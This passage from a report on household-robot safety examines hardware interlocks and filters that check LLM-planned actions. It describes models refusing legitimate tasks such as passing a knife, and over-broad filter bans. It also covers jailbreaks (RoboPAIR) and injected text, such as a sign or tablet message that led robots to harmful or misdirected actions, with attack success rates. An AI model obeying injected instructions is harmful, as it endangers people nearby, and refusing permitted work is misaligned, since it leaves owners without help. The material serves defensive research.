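Multiplying the average probabilities of the five conditions for harm can understate the risk, because a single cloud flaw can give an attacker both access and command. If the flaw gives root access, it can also defeat the software safeguards. The attacker can then use the robots' cameras to look for a home where the robot could do damage, so the robot's capability in that home matters more than its capability in an average one. One hostile person who controls a fleet is also enough to meet the intent condition for every home in it.

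The risks to different homes are also linked, because their robots connect to the same maker's servers. Suppose *N* homes have the same robot, and each has a chance *q* of being harmed by an attack in a given year. The expected number of harmed homes is *Nq* whether or not the attacks are independent. If they are independent, the chance that no home is harmed is (1 − *q*)^*N*, which shrinks quickly as *N* grows. If one shared flaw harms either every home or none, the chance that no home is harmed is 1 − *q* for any *N*.

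The lack of injuries so far is more reassuring if attacks on different homes are independent than if they all depend on one shared flaw. If attacks are independent, a year without incident in a million homes provides a million pieces of evidence that *q* is small. If they depend on one flaw, that year provides closer to a single piece of evidence, because the same server protects or exposes every home. Real fleets lie somewhere in between, since some attackers steal one family's password and others exploit a flaw in the whole service.

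Even an attacker who controlled a whole fleet of robots wouldn't injure someone in every home. The same order might send one vacuum towards the stairs and another into a sofa, and many would be on their chargers with nobody nearby. The robots would also keep any protection that a message from the server couldn't change, such as a motor too weak to break a finger.

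## Emergency stops, force limits and other hardware safeguards

A safeguard is independent only if it still works when an intruder has root access to the robot's main computer. It needs its own sensors, so that it doesn't rely on readings the intruder could falsify, and its own circuitry, so that it can stop the motors without the main computer. The main computer must also be unable to switch it off through any command, setting or update.

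The thermal fuse in a hairdryer works without a computer, melting when it gets too hot and cutting the power. The Go2's obstacle avoidance lacked this independence, because the planner could turn it off on request. Feng and colleagues call the robot's physical layer the last line of defence, and argue that robots still need mechanical interlocks even if their AI behaves better.

### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

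Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six people massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. The Therac-25 relied more on software for this protection.

The Therac-25 and the older Therac-20 make a good comparison because they shared code. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators linked to deaths in Tyler, Texas. Hardware interlocks on the Therac-20 limited the consequences.

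After the accidents with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s, the manufacturer added a circuit that detected unsafe radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe the circuit as protection against both hardware failures and software errors. Engineers also retrofitted interlocks to two functions, even though an inspection of the software had found no fault in them. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the code was too complex for the inspection to give much confidence. A household robot that uses a language model has far more code than the Therac-25 did.

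The overdoses were accidents, but the case for interlocks is stronger when someone is attacking the machine. An attacker will search for the sequence of keys that triggers a bug, which an operator would only hit by chance. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, criticises engineers who rely on estimates that a failure is improbable, and recommends designing for the worst case. She also observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, which defeats much of their purpose.

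### A red button and a stop command

In the simplest emergency stop, current flowing through a red button holds a relay in the motors' power supply closed. Pressing the button breaks that current, so the relay opens and the motors lose power. No program has to run, so an attacker who controls every computer on the robot can't prevent the shutdown.

A stop button in a phone app only sends a message, like any other command from the app. An attacker who controls the maker's server or the robot's software can discard the message, and one who jams the Wi-Fi can keep it from arriving.

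INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes what can go wrong with stop commands on a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. The advisory, from July 27, lists three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's app:

- The control interface required no login. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop.
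- Someone with a modified app could join a session in progress without the operator noticing.
- An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

INCIBE reported no fix, and Modern Robotics & A.I. was still repeating that on December 4.

The operator's stop command used a connection that an attacker could take over. This is more serious than an attacker being able to stop the robot, because stopping is usually safe, except on a staircase or when someone depends on what the robot is doing. The unprotected interface also accepted a "play" command, so an attacker might have been able to restart a robot that its operator had just stopped, although INCIBE doesn't report testing this.

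Leveson's rule is that a machine should be easy to put into a safe state and hard to put into an unsafe one. In a home, anyone in the room should be able to stop the robot, including a guest who has never seen it, but restarting it should require pressing a button on its body. A remote attacker could then cause a nuisance by stopping the robot, but couldn't restart it.

To use a stop button on the robot's body, someone has to reach it, perhaps while the robot is swinging its arms. A handheld stop can avoid this if it has its own radio link to a receiver on the power relay. The handset sends a coded signal continuously, and the relay opens when the signal ends, whether someone has pressed the button or the handset's battery has died. The code needs a secret key, or an intruder could imitate the handset, much as DARKNAVY's researchers imitated the G1's remote control. Jamming the signal would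 stop the robot, which is acceptable for a vacuum but not for a humanoid that needs power to stay upright.

### What each safeguard leaves open

The table is accurate only if each safeguard is independent of the robot's software. Many products have software versions of these safeguards, which an intruder with root access could switch off.

| Safeguard | Independent version | What it survives | Harm it leaves open |
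|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Button that breaks the motor supply | Any hijack, once someone presses it | Anything before the press; a fall; an essential task left undone |
| Torque and speed limits | Circuit that caps current and voltage | Root access | Cuts, burns and pinching |
| Low-energy actuators | Weak motors and light limbs | Any hijack | Sharp or hot objects; tripping |
| Contact sensing | Bumper wired to the power relay | Root access | The first impact; spilled liquids |
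| Safety-rated controller | Separate computer with its own sensors | Root access to the main computer | Dangerous acts within its limits; flaws of its own |
| Microphone switch | Switch that disconnects the microphone | Eavesdropping and spoken attacks | Orders over the network or in print |
| Camera shutter | Cover that a person slides by hand | Spying and printed attacks | Movement, now without sight |

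A circuit can limit an electric motor's torque and speed whatever the software commands. The motor's torque is proportional to its current, and its top speed without a load is proportional to its voltage, so capping the current and voltage limits both.

A force limit low enough to prevent a painful blow or grip would also prevent heavy lifting. Holding a full kettle, which weighs about 3 kilograms, takes about 30 newtons, well below the 100 or so at which pain begins on the arm. But holding 25 kilograms, which the Figure 02 could carry, takes about 245 newtons, or 123 per hand if the robot uses both. A maker could set a low limit for ordinary chores and add a physical switch that the owner holds down for heavy lifting, but even the low limit would let a hijacked robot pour a kettle of boiling water over someone.

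A torque limit allows more force closer to the joint. If an elbow motor can produce 30 newtons at a hand 30 centimetres away, it can produce 90 newtons at a point 10 centimetres from the elbow. The limit therefore protects a child's finger less in the crook of the robot's arm than in its hand, so the maker also has to shape the joint to keep fingers out.

A contact sensor can't prevent the first touch, so it works best on slow robots. If the robot is holding a knife, pressure-sensitive skin on its arm won't detect the blade touching someone. A force sensor in the wrist might, but the blade could already have cut the person.

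A safety-rated controller is a small dedicated computer that checks speed, force or position and cuts the power when a value exceeds its limit. The rating describes how rarely dangerous random failures occur. At performance level d, a common rating for machinery, they occur less than once per million hours of operation, or about 114 years. The rating doesn't cover an intruder rewriting the controller's program, so the main computer must have no way to change that program.

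Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin School, proposes a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. The brake is much easier to make independent of the rest of the robot, because enforcing a zone requires locating people, which takes separate cameras and complicated software. The more a safeguard has to detect about the room, the more code it needs, and the more likely that code is to contain a flaw an attacker can use.

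Microphone switches and camera shutters protect privacy better than they prevent injury. A switch that physically disconnects the microphone blocks injected speech, but it also disables spoken stop commands. If a robot depends on its cameras to move, closing the shutter should also cut power to its wheels or legs so that an intruder can't move it while the cameras are blocked.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

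Cutting the power makes a robot vacuum safe because it can't fall over, but a walking humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. The engineering association IEEE (2025) points out that locking every joint and switching off the power, the normal way to make a fixed robot arm safe, doesn't necessarily make a humanoid safe. If a humanoid is leaning by three degrees when it shuts down and its centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the floor, it hits the ground in roughly a second.

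To avoid the fall, some software has to keep working after the emergency stop, and an attacker may control that software. IEEE's example of a classification for humanoids sorts their responses to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power into five levels, which differ in how much they depend on:

| Level | What the robot does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything at once | Nothing |
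| 1 | Uses brakes to absorb the energy of its movement | The brakes |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it, and covers its dangerous surfaces | Joint power and a fixed routine |
| 3 | Looks around and plans the safest way to a safe position | Joint power, sensors and a planner |
| 4 | Always moves so that a sudden loss of power would endanger nobody | The control software, before anything goes wrong |

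A variant of level 3 keeps enough power in the joints to finish the movement after the main supply fails. The higher levels give better protection against accidents, but not necessarily against hijacking. At level 4, the robot is safe only because its software has been keeping it in positions from which it would fall away from people. An intruder with root access could make it lean over a cot. Level 3 has a similar weakness if the planner runs on the main computer.

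Level 2 may be the best compromise for a home, because a small separate controller could run the crouch with its own balance sensor and battery. Pressing the button would disconnect the main computer from the joints and start the crouch, and a hardware timer would cut the power a few seconds later even if the crouch failed. Engineers call a controlled stop followed by a power cut a category 1 stop. If the main computer ran the crouch instead, an attacker could use those seconds to swing the arm again.

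Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes several of these designs, which the company tried on its industrial humanoid, Digit. The third generation initially had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot would fall if it lost communication with the controller. Later, the company put a safety controller inside the robot to step in when the main system made a mistake, and added a category 1 stop and a handheld control for the customer's staff. These measures still couldn't guarantee the safety of people nearby, so Digits work behind physical barriers.

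Agility wants its fifth-generation robot to work near people without barriers, but at a safe distance. A robot can't keep that distance while handing someone a cup in a small kitchen. The company says a home would require more advanced technology and stronger evidence of safety than a factory. It has a commercial reason to stress how hard safety is, since it sells safety as an advantage over competitors, but it is also describing the limits of its own product.

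A simpler solution is to mount the arms on a wide, heavy wheeled base, which stays upright without power. An ordinary power-cutting button then works, although the robot might still drop whatever it was holding. Such a robot can't climb stairs, but many chores don't require that.

### What the standards cover

No standard for household humanoids in particular has been finished. The relevant documents each cover part of the problem:

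| Standard or law | Robots covered | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, 2014 edition | Personal care robots | In force in June 2026 |
| ISO 13482, revised | Service robots in homes and businesses | Final draft in the approval phase in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots on industrial sites | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| IEC 63682 | Indoor household robots | Draft for committee vote, 2026 |
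| UL 3300 | Service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots | In use |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery, with exceptions | Applies from January 20, 2027 |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says a revision of ISO 13482 will replace the 2014 edition. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), adds clauses on cybersecurity and data protection, and its contents also list protection against unauthorized use, restart interlocks, speed control and force control. Cybersecurity and data privacy take up about two of the draft's 124 pages, compared with 17 for the performance of safety functions. The draft excludes toys, as well as cleaning robots and lawn mowers that other standards cover, so it leaves out nearly all the robots now in homes.

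In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticizes the proposed revision for setting no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms. The complaint about test methods is a little harsh, since the draft includes an example of how to evaluate braking distance. An ISO standard can't provide enforcement, because companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or a customer requires them to. But without force limits, two makers could both follow the standard and sell robots that hit with very different forces.

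ISO's planned standard for balancing robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, won't cover homes. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for other settings. But IEEE found that existing specialised robot standards assume a fixed or stable base, and that ISO 13482 requires only sufficient stability. Its draft revision covers instability in more detail, including during travel, while carrying loads and after collisions. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work on the balancing standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so even the industrial version may not appear until 2028.

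IEC 63682 may prove more relevant to families. DIN's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) lists the draft, which covers reasonably foreseeable hazards from indoor household robots, including mobile ones. The original proposal excluded robot vacuums, which have a separate standard, according to BSI's *Household and similar electrical appliances*.

UL 3300 is a certification standard from the American safety company UL. When introducing it, UL (2020) said it addressed movement, fire, electric shock, the robot's users and surroundings, and "external manipulation". That phrase could mean a robot handling objects or a person interfering with the robot, so it is weak evidence of protection against hacking. According to ANSI, the standard excludes robots that move or steady people, including at home, so it doesn't cover a machine that lifts an older person out of bed. The US workplace safety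 agency has recognised UL's certifications under the standard since December 31, 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *UL LLC Levels Up*, but this recognition doesn't require home robots to be certified.

The EU Machinery Regulation has the clearest rules on tampering. Connecting a machine to a remote device must not create a hazardous situation. Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must record evidence of interference. Where the risks call for it, the control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause danger. Most machines also need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. The regulation doesn't require hardware protection against hackers, so a maker could try to meet these requirements with well-protected software.

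The EU Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover. A robot vacuum fits that exception well, but it is less clear whether a humanoid that cooks and folds laundry is a household appliance. Until January 20, 2027, the older Machinery Directive applies, which doesn't contain the regulation's rules on malicious interference.

China's 2026 framework for humanoid standards calls for emergency stops and force limits, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). It also requires a robot that loses its connection to go into a safe state, such as freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms. Freezing may not be safe for a robot that has to balance, and the lost-connection rule wouldn't help against a hijacker who keeps the connection working.

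### What makers tell buyers

Makers of home humanoids give buyers much less detail about emergency stops than Agility gives its industrial customers. 1X promotes NEO's light, soft body and tendon-driven joints, and Figure promotes the Figure 03's soft materials and protected battery. These features are useful because a hacker cannot remove them remotely. But neither company appears to have disclosed the maximum force its robot's hand can exert, whether hardware or software enforces that limit, or what the robot does when someone cuts its power.

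Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told an industry conference that humanoid makers were "silent with regards to safety" and didn't even have a basic red stop button, according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*. Her claim about competitors was sweeping, but they could easily answer it by publishing their stopping methods and test results.

Stacker reports that Kachaka, a small wheeled robot made by Preferred Robotics, uses AI to recognise obstacles and areas where it can drive, while conventional, predictable software decides how it moves. This should make jailbreaks and injected text less dangerous, though the robot could still go the wrong way if the AI misreads the room. An intruder with root access could replace the movement software too, so this design isn't an independent safeguard.

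## Filters that check actions before the robot moves

With an action filter, the robot moves only if the filter approves the action. Because the filter takes account of what is nearby, it might distinguish a kettle held over a mug from one held over a child's arm, which a force limit can't do.

### A second model that never receives the request

The group that created the RoboPAIR jailbreak also built a defence against it, RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025). Before the robot goes into service, its maker gives RoboGuard a few general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and a description of the robot's functions.

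While the robot is working, a second LLM reads those rules together with the system's world model, a map of regions, objects and the paths between them. It turns each general rule into a specific one for the robot's surroundings. For example, if the map shows a person in the hallway, the rule against harming people becomes an order not to drive to that person.

This second model never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak prompt reaches only the planner. The jailbreak can succeed completely against the planner without changing the rules that RoboGuard applies to its plan.

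The second model writes its rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, and software translates the planner's steps into the same notation. A conventional program then checks the plan against the rules, and a plan that breaks none of them goes ahead unchanged.

Ravichandran and colleagues say that RoboGuard replaces a plan that fails its safety check with a safe one that follows the user's wishes as closely as possible. But their published algorithm discards the whole plan, including any safe steps, and returns only the safety rules, which mostly state what the robot must avoid. The planner presumably has to try again.

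### "Never hold a knife while near a person"

In temporal logic, this household rule is:

G ¬(holding_knife ∧ near_person)

G means "at every step", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The robot may hold a knife or be near a person, but never both at the same step.

Suppose the robot has to take a knife from the counter to a drawer while a child is sitting at the kitchen table. The short route passes the table, and the long route goes around the other side of the room.

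| Step | Holding the knife? | Near the child, short route? | Near the child, long route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the counter | No | No | No |
| Grasp the knife | Yes | No | No |
| Carry the knife to the drawer | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Put the knife in the drawer | No | No | No |

The short route breaks the rule at the third step, so the whole plan fails the check. The long route passes, and so would a plan in which the robot leaves the knife on the counter until the child has gone.

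Temporal logic can also express the order of events. In one of RoboGuard's examples, the second model applied a rule against blocking exits to a particular doorway. It wrote G(goto(doorway) → F ¬goto(doorway)), where the arrow means "if … then" and F means "at some later point". The robot may go to the doorway as long as it leaves again. This is more useful than banning the robot from doorways, which would confine it to one room. But the model's written reasoning included a requirement that the robot leave *immediately*, which the formula omits, so a robot could block the doorway for an hour before moving and still satisfy the formula.

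The knife formula is short, but applying it takes a lot of information. RoboGuard's published version handles actions such as going to a place or inspecting an object. To enforce the knife rule, it would also need a world model that records what the gripper is holding and where everyone is. Someone would also have to decide how close counts as "near".

### From 92% to 2.3%

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with GPT-4o as both the second model and the planner for the Clearpath Jackal, the wheeled robot from the RoboPAIR experiments. They took seven harmful tasks from those experiments, worded each in ten ways, and tried every version on a small indoor map, a large indoor map and an outdoor map, for a total of 210 attempts per attack. The figures below are the share of attempts in which the robot would have carried out the harmful plan.

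| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, run against RoboGuard | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the world model | – | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to RoboGuard's rules | – | 3.8% |
| The same, with access to both | – | 5.2% |

The paper's summary says that RoboGuard reduces unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%, which is true only of attacks prepared without it. An attacker who can practise against RoboGuard does somewhat better. The difference between 2.3% and 5.2% is only about six attempts in 210, which could be chance, but the rate rises with each increase in access, as one would expect. Even 5.2% is a very large improvement on 92.3%. (The 0.1% must be a slip or come from a larger test, since one success in 210 would be about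 0.5%.)

Much of the protection comes from having the second model reason in writing before it states a rule. In tests on the office building map, 3 of 70 attacks succeeded. Without the written reasoning, 9 succeeded, and when the researchers also made the model's output more random, 18 did. The program that checks plans against the rules worked equally well each time, but the rules had become worse. In one example without reasoning, the model produced a rule that banned the robot from a doorway instead of one that protected a person.

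On a real Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it, though the true success rate with RoboGuard could still be as high as 10%. RoboGuard's rules depend on the robot's map. In one run, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no relevant rule and let the robot explore. Once the robot had detected someone and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a new rule and blocked the collision. If the robot had mistaken the person for a coat stand, RoboGuard would not have written that rule.

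Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on an accurate world model. They also say that temporal logic may be unsuitable where the details of continuous movement matter, and that VLAs, which skip the written plan, need their own filters. The tests are also of limited use for judging kitchen robots, because the robot only drove around and looked at things. RoboGuard allowed all the safe tasks, but there were only ten, and they involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas.

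### A speed limit that depends on distance

A *control barrier function* handles continuous movement better. It is a formula that stays positive as long as the robot is in a safe position, and the filter limits how fast its value may fall. For a robot that must stay half a metre from people, the formula could be

h = d − 0.5

where *d* is the distance to the nearest person in metres. The filter then enforces

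ḣ ≥ −h

where ḣ is the change in *h* per second. If the person is standing still, *h* falls at exactly the speed at which the robot approaches, so the robot's approach speed in metres per second can never exceed *h*.

| Distance to the person | h | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | None |

If the planner commands a speed of 0.6 metres per second at a distance of 0.7 metres, the filter reduces the speed to 0.2 and lets the robot continue. A robot that starts 1.5 metres away and always approaches as fast as the filter allows will be 0.87 metres away after one second, 0.64 after two and 0.55 after three. It keeps slowing down and never gets as close as half a metre.

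But if someone walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, then at 0.7 metres the robot has to back away at 0.8 metres per second to satisfy the rule, which it can't do with a wall behind it. The robot also has to brake hard enough. If it approaches at the full permitted speed from 1.5 metres, it has to slow by 1 metre per second every second at first, and a heavy humanoid might not manage that without falling over. Engineers can account for braking in the formula, but the robot then has to move more slowly.

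Feng and colleagues suggest judging how controllable a robot is partly by how often it satisfies its barrier functions, and partly by how quickly its hardware interlocks respond. Using both is sensible because the filter runs in software and may fail. But a barrier function covers only the hazards that someone has turned into a formula. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *LEASH* (2026) that an arm can follow a collision-free path and still put a phone in water.

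### Everywhere the robot could be in the next second

*Reachability analysis* calculates everywhere the robot could end up, given its speed, its brakes and the delays in its software. If a person could be in any of those places by then, the filter blocks the movement. This suits robots controlled by language models because the filter only has to check that the robot could still stop in time, even in the worst case, if it made the movement the model has proposed. It doesn't have to predict the model's next command.

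Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It covers 0.2 metres before it starts braking and another 0.25 metres while braking, so it stops after 0.45 metres and 0.7 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.05 metres in that time. The filter can therefore approve the movement only if the person is at least 1.5 metres away.

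That rules out most of a small kitchen. At 0.3 metres per second, the same calculation gives about 0.6 metres, so the robot could work near people if it moved slowly. The result also depends on the assumed walking speed. A child running at 3 metres per second would cover twice the distance, so a maker who allowed for that would have to limit the robot to a very low speed.

### Did the owner ask for this?

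None of these checks would stop a robot from unlocking the back door for a burglar, since the robot can do so gently and without going near anyone. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, September 2026) addresses such cases. Its main example is a hospital robot that has to take medicine to Station 101. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a notice redirecting all deliveries to Station 103. The route to Station 103 is safe, so a filter that checks only for danger approves it, and the medicine goes to the wrong place.

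AuthGuard-R turns the user's request into a structured "mission" before the robot starts. The mission names the robot, lists the permitted actions, objects and places, and sets an expiry time and limits such as a maximum speed. The user confirms it and signs it with a digital key. The LLM may then suggest any action, but the robot performs it only if the signed mission permits it and it passes a separate safety filter. Text that the robot reads through its camera can inform the plan but can't change the destination.

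AuthGuard-R checks every step, not only the request, so it also narrows the gap that signed orders leave when the planner runs in the cloud.

Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 attacks in which injected text tried to change the mission. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the injected text in 23 of 120 attacks, and Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, did so in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 resulting actions. It also blocked 11 unauthorized actions that the researchers wrote by hand, and allowed all seven legitimate actions in the same test.

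The 109 rejections are limited evidence, because AuthGuard-R applies fixed rules and many of the trials repeated the same kind of violation. They show that the program works as its designers intended, but not that owners would write good missions. In an early test, the researchers' own mission didn't say that the robot should return to its base only if its battery was low, and AuthGuard-R let an attack send it back. After they added the condition, AuthGuard-R rejected the same action. All the tests ran in software that handles symbolic actions, without a simulator or a robot.

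The approach also requires some patience from the owner, who must specify which package and which office before the system will accept "bring the package to the office". Hospital staff may tolerate such questions for every delivery, but a family probably won't every time someone wants a cup of tea. A maker could require signed missions only for tasks involving locks, medicines, knives or cameras, and let the robot fetch slippers without one.

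### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV tests

Rules can also stay in ordinary language, as in a *robot constitution*, a list of rules that the maker puts in the model's prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) generated such lists automatically in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices and had an image model add something dangerous, such as a small child next to the robot. A language model then proposed good and bad instructions for the altered scene, with rules to prevent the bad ones. They also used hospital injury reports.

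Automatically written rules can be clumsy, so the researchers added a process that looks for exceptions to each rule and amends the rule accordingly. This raised one constitution's agreement with human judgement from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, which was higher than with rules written by people or with no rules.

At 84.3% agreement, the model still disagrees with people in about one case in six. Many of those disagreements may be harmless, because the human judges were asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which is broader than whether it was dangerous. Even so, the model shouldn't be a robot's last safeguard. A constitution in the planner's own prompt is also weak against a jailbreak, because the attacker is trying to fool the same planner that reads the rules. The constitution works more like a filter if a second model uses it to check each instruction.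 Sermanet and colleagues found that long, detailed constitutions held up better than short ones when the underlying model was hostile or compromised.

They also released the ASIMOV benchmark to test whether models recognise danger in everyday scenes. The report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, with videos and questions about the physical limits of particular robots. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, every major model tested on ASIMOV-2.0 broke the safety constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. Those models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025.

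The third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026. It tests whether a reasoning model refuses to pass unsafe actions on to a VLA, and whether it asks a person for help when it is unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Agentic with a new reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and had it resume work once the area was clear. They also say the model did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people.

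Google DeepMind reported these results itself. In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including anywhere a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. This seems to include a humanoid robot carrying boiling water through a family kitchen.

*ARC* also objects that testing a model's behaviour doesn't settle what a particular robot may do in a particular place. It proposes its own certification scheme to fill this gap, but the objection is fair, because a high ASIMOV score doesn't show whether a particular family wants its robot to open the medicine cabinet.

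### Three gates around the newest models

LEASH (Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) provides the best recent evidence on filters, with tests on current models. It gives the planner a written safety policy and puts three checks, or gates, around it. One examines the owner's request, another examines each action before it starts, and the last pauses a long movement just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something. Each gate sends the current camera images to a fast "decision model", which returns a safety score instead of writing text. If the score is too low, the robot doesn't proceed.

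The researchers ran each of 92 tasks three times in simulation. Some requests were harmful in themselves, and others became dangerous because of an object on the route, an injected instruction or something the owner had said earlier. The harm rate includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

| Planner | Harm, without LEASH | Harm, with LEASH | Safe success, without LEASH | Safe success, with LEASH |
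|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Even the best planners did something dangerous in roughly one run in ten without extra protection. LEASH lowered the harm rate for every model without making the robots less useful. GPT-6 Luna's rate fell the furthest, but at 12.7% it was still the highest of the four, partly because Luna moved unsteadily in simulation, knocking things over and colliding with people.

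The team also ran 13 tasks on a real arm. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each caused harm in two to five tasks without LEASH and in none with it. No harm in 13 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 25%, so these results support the simulation findings but are weak evidence on their own. Grok 4.7 caused harm in ten runs without LEASH and in five with it.

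It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the gates, because the planner also had the written policy. Because of the cost, Zhu and colleagues didn't test each part separately. With the two strongest GPT models, the first gate stopped about half of the harmful requests in simulation, and the planner refused the rest.

Prompt injection rarely worked on these models. Apart from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, it succeeded once, when GPT-6.1 Sol read an instruction on a tablet screen and picked up a knife instead of the ketchup. Older models did much worse with notes and signs. But the benchmark has only 14 fixed injection tasks, and a patient attacker would keep trying new wording.

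### What each filter has to trust

Every filter replaces trust in the planner with trust in something else.

| Filter | What it checks | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | The plan, against rules for this room | The second LLM and the world model |
| Control barrier function | Speed, against distance | The distance sensor and the formula |
| Reachability analysis | Everywhere the robot could be | The sensors and the assumed speeds |
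| AuthGuard-R | Each action, against a signed mission | The owner's key, the mission's wording and the robot's estimate of where it is |
| Constitution | An instruction, against written rules | The model that reads the rules |
| LEASH | The request, each action, and each release or pour | The camera images and the decision model |

False sensor data can mislead all of these filters, though AuthGuard-R is sometimes an exception because its check of a destination or an object's name doesn't depend on what the camera sees. If a distance sensor reads 0.3 metres too far, the barrier function above will let the robot come within 0.2 metres of a person while recording that it stayed half a metre away. Even with AuthGuard-R, a robot that is wrong about which room it is in can perform an authorized action in the wrong place. A second, independent sensor helps because the attacker then has to deceive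 both in the same way.

An attacker with root access can switch off a filter that runs on the main computer instead of having to fool it. Chepuri and Srivastava say their proofs don't apply if an intruder has compromised AuthGuard-R itself. The simplest filters have an advantage here. A control barrier function is a short calculation that could run on a separate safety controller with its own distance sensor, where the main computer couldn't alter it. RoboGuard and LEASH each need a large model, which is much harder to isolate and will often run on someone else's server.

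AuthGuard-R's guarantees also exclude a malicious user who is allowed to sign missions, such as a former partner whose key is still valid.

The hardest problem is harm that builds up from steps that each look harmless. Action-level manipulation exploits this, and a filter that checks one action at a time will tend to miss it. Temporal logic can handle some cases because its rules can refer to the past, such as a rule against serving a drink in any cup that has held bleach since its last wash. But someone has to think of the rule, and the world model has to have recorded that the cup held bleach. The Binghamton team's PROTEA keeps such a record but relies on an LLM to identify the danger. LEASH's gates check only a short history of recent actions, so they depend on the planner to keep track of anything earlier.

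Using several filters together should help, though less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If RoboGuard misses 2.3% of attacks and another filter independently misses 5%, about one attack in 870 gets past both. But if both filters use the same world model and it omits the child, they will both miss the same attack.

### Delay, refusals and false warnings

LEASH adds little delay, at least for slow robots. With the two GPT models that Zhu and colleagues timed, it lengthened the average simulated task by 1.66%, from 245.2 to 249.3 seconds, and added about half a cent to a cost of 79 cents. The percentage is low partly because the planner takes so long. The researchers first tried GPT-6 Luna as the judge, but each check took about 20 seconds, and with ten or more checks per task, that would have nearly doubled the time. However, GPT-6 Astra safely completed more tasks with Luna checking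 its actions (88.4%) than with the faster model (80.8%).

Refusing legitimate tasks is a bigger problem. On the real arm, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never managed to move a cleaver safely around a person's hand or to pass someone a small knife, with or without LEASH. They failed no other tasks with LEASH. In some runs the robot never started the movement, and in others it lifted its arm and then stopped. The two GPT models rarely declined such tasks in simulation.

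A strict rule would permanently block some safe actions. "Never hold a knife while near a person" forbids handing the owner a knife, however carefully the robot does it. RoboGuard's second model once banned the Jackal from inspecting a drill because a drill can hurt someone, which would frustrate an owner who had asked where the drill was. The Dream API, a commercial service for controlling robots, caused no harm in an adapted set of Zhu and colleagues' tests but safely completed only 28.2% of the runs. It would not put down a plate after the user mentioned a peanut allergy.

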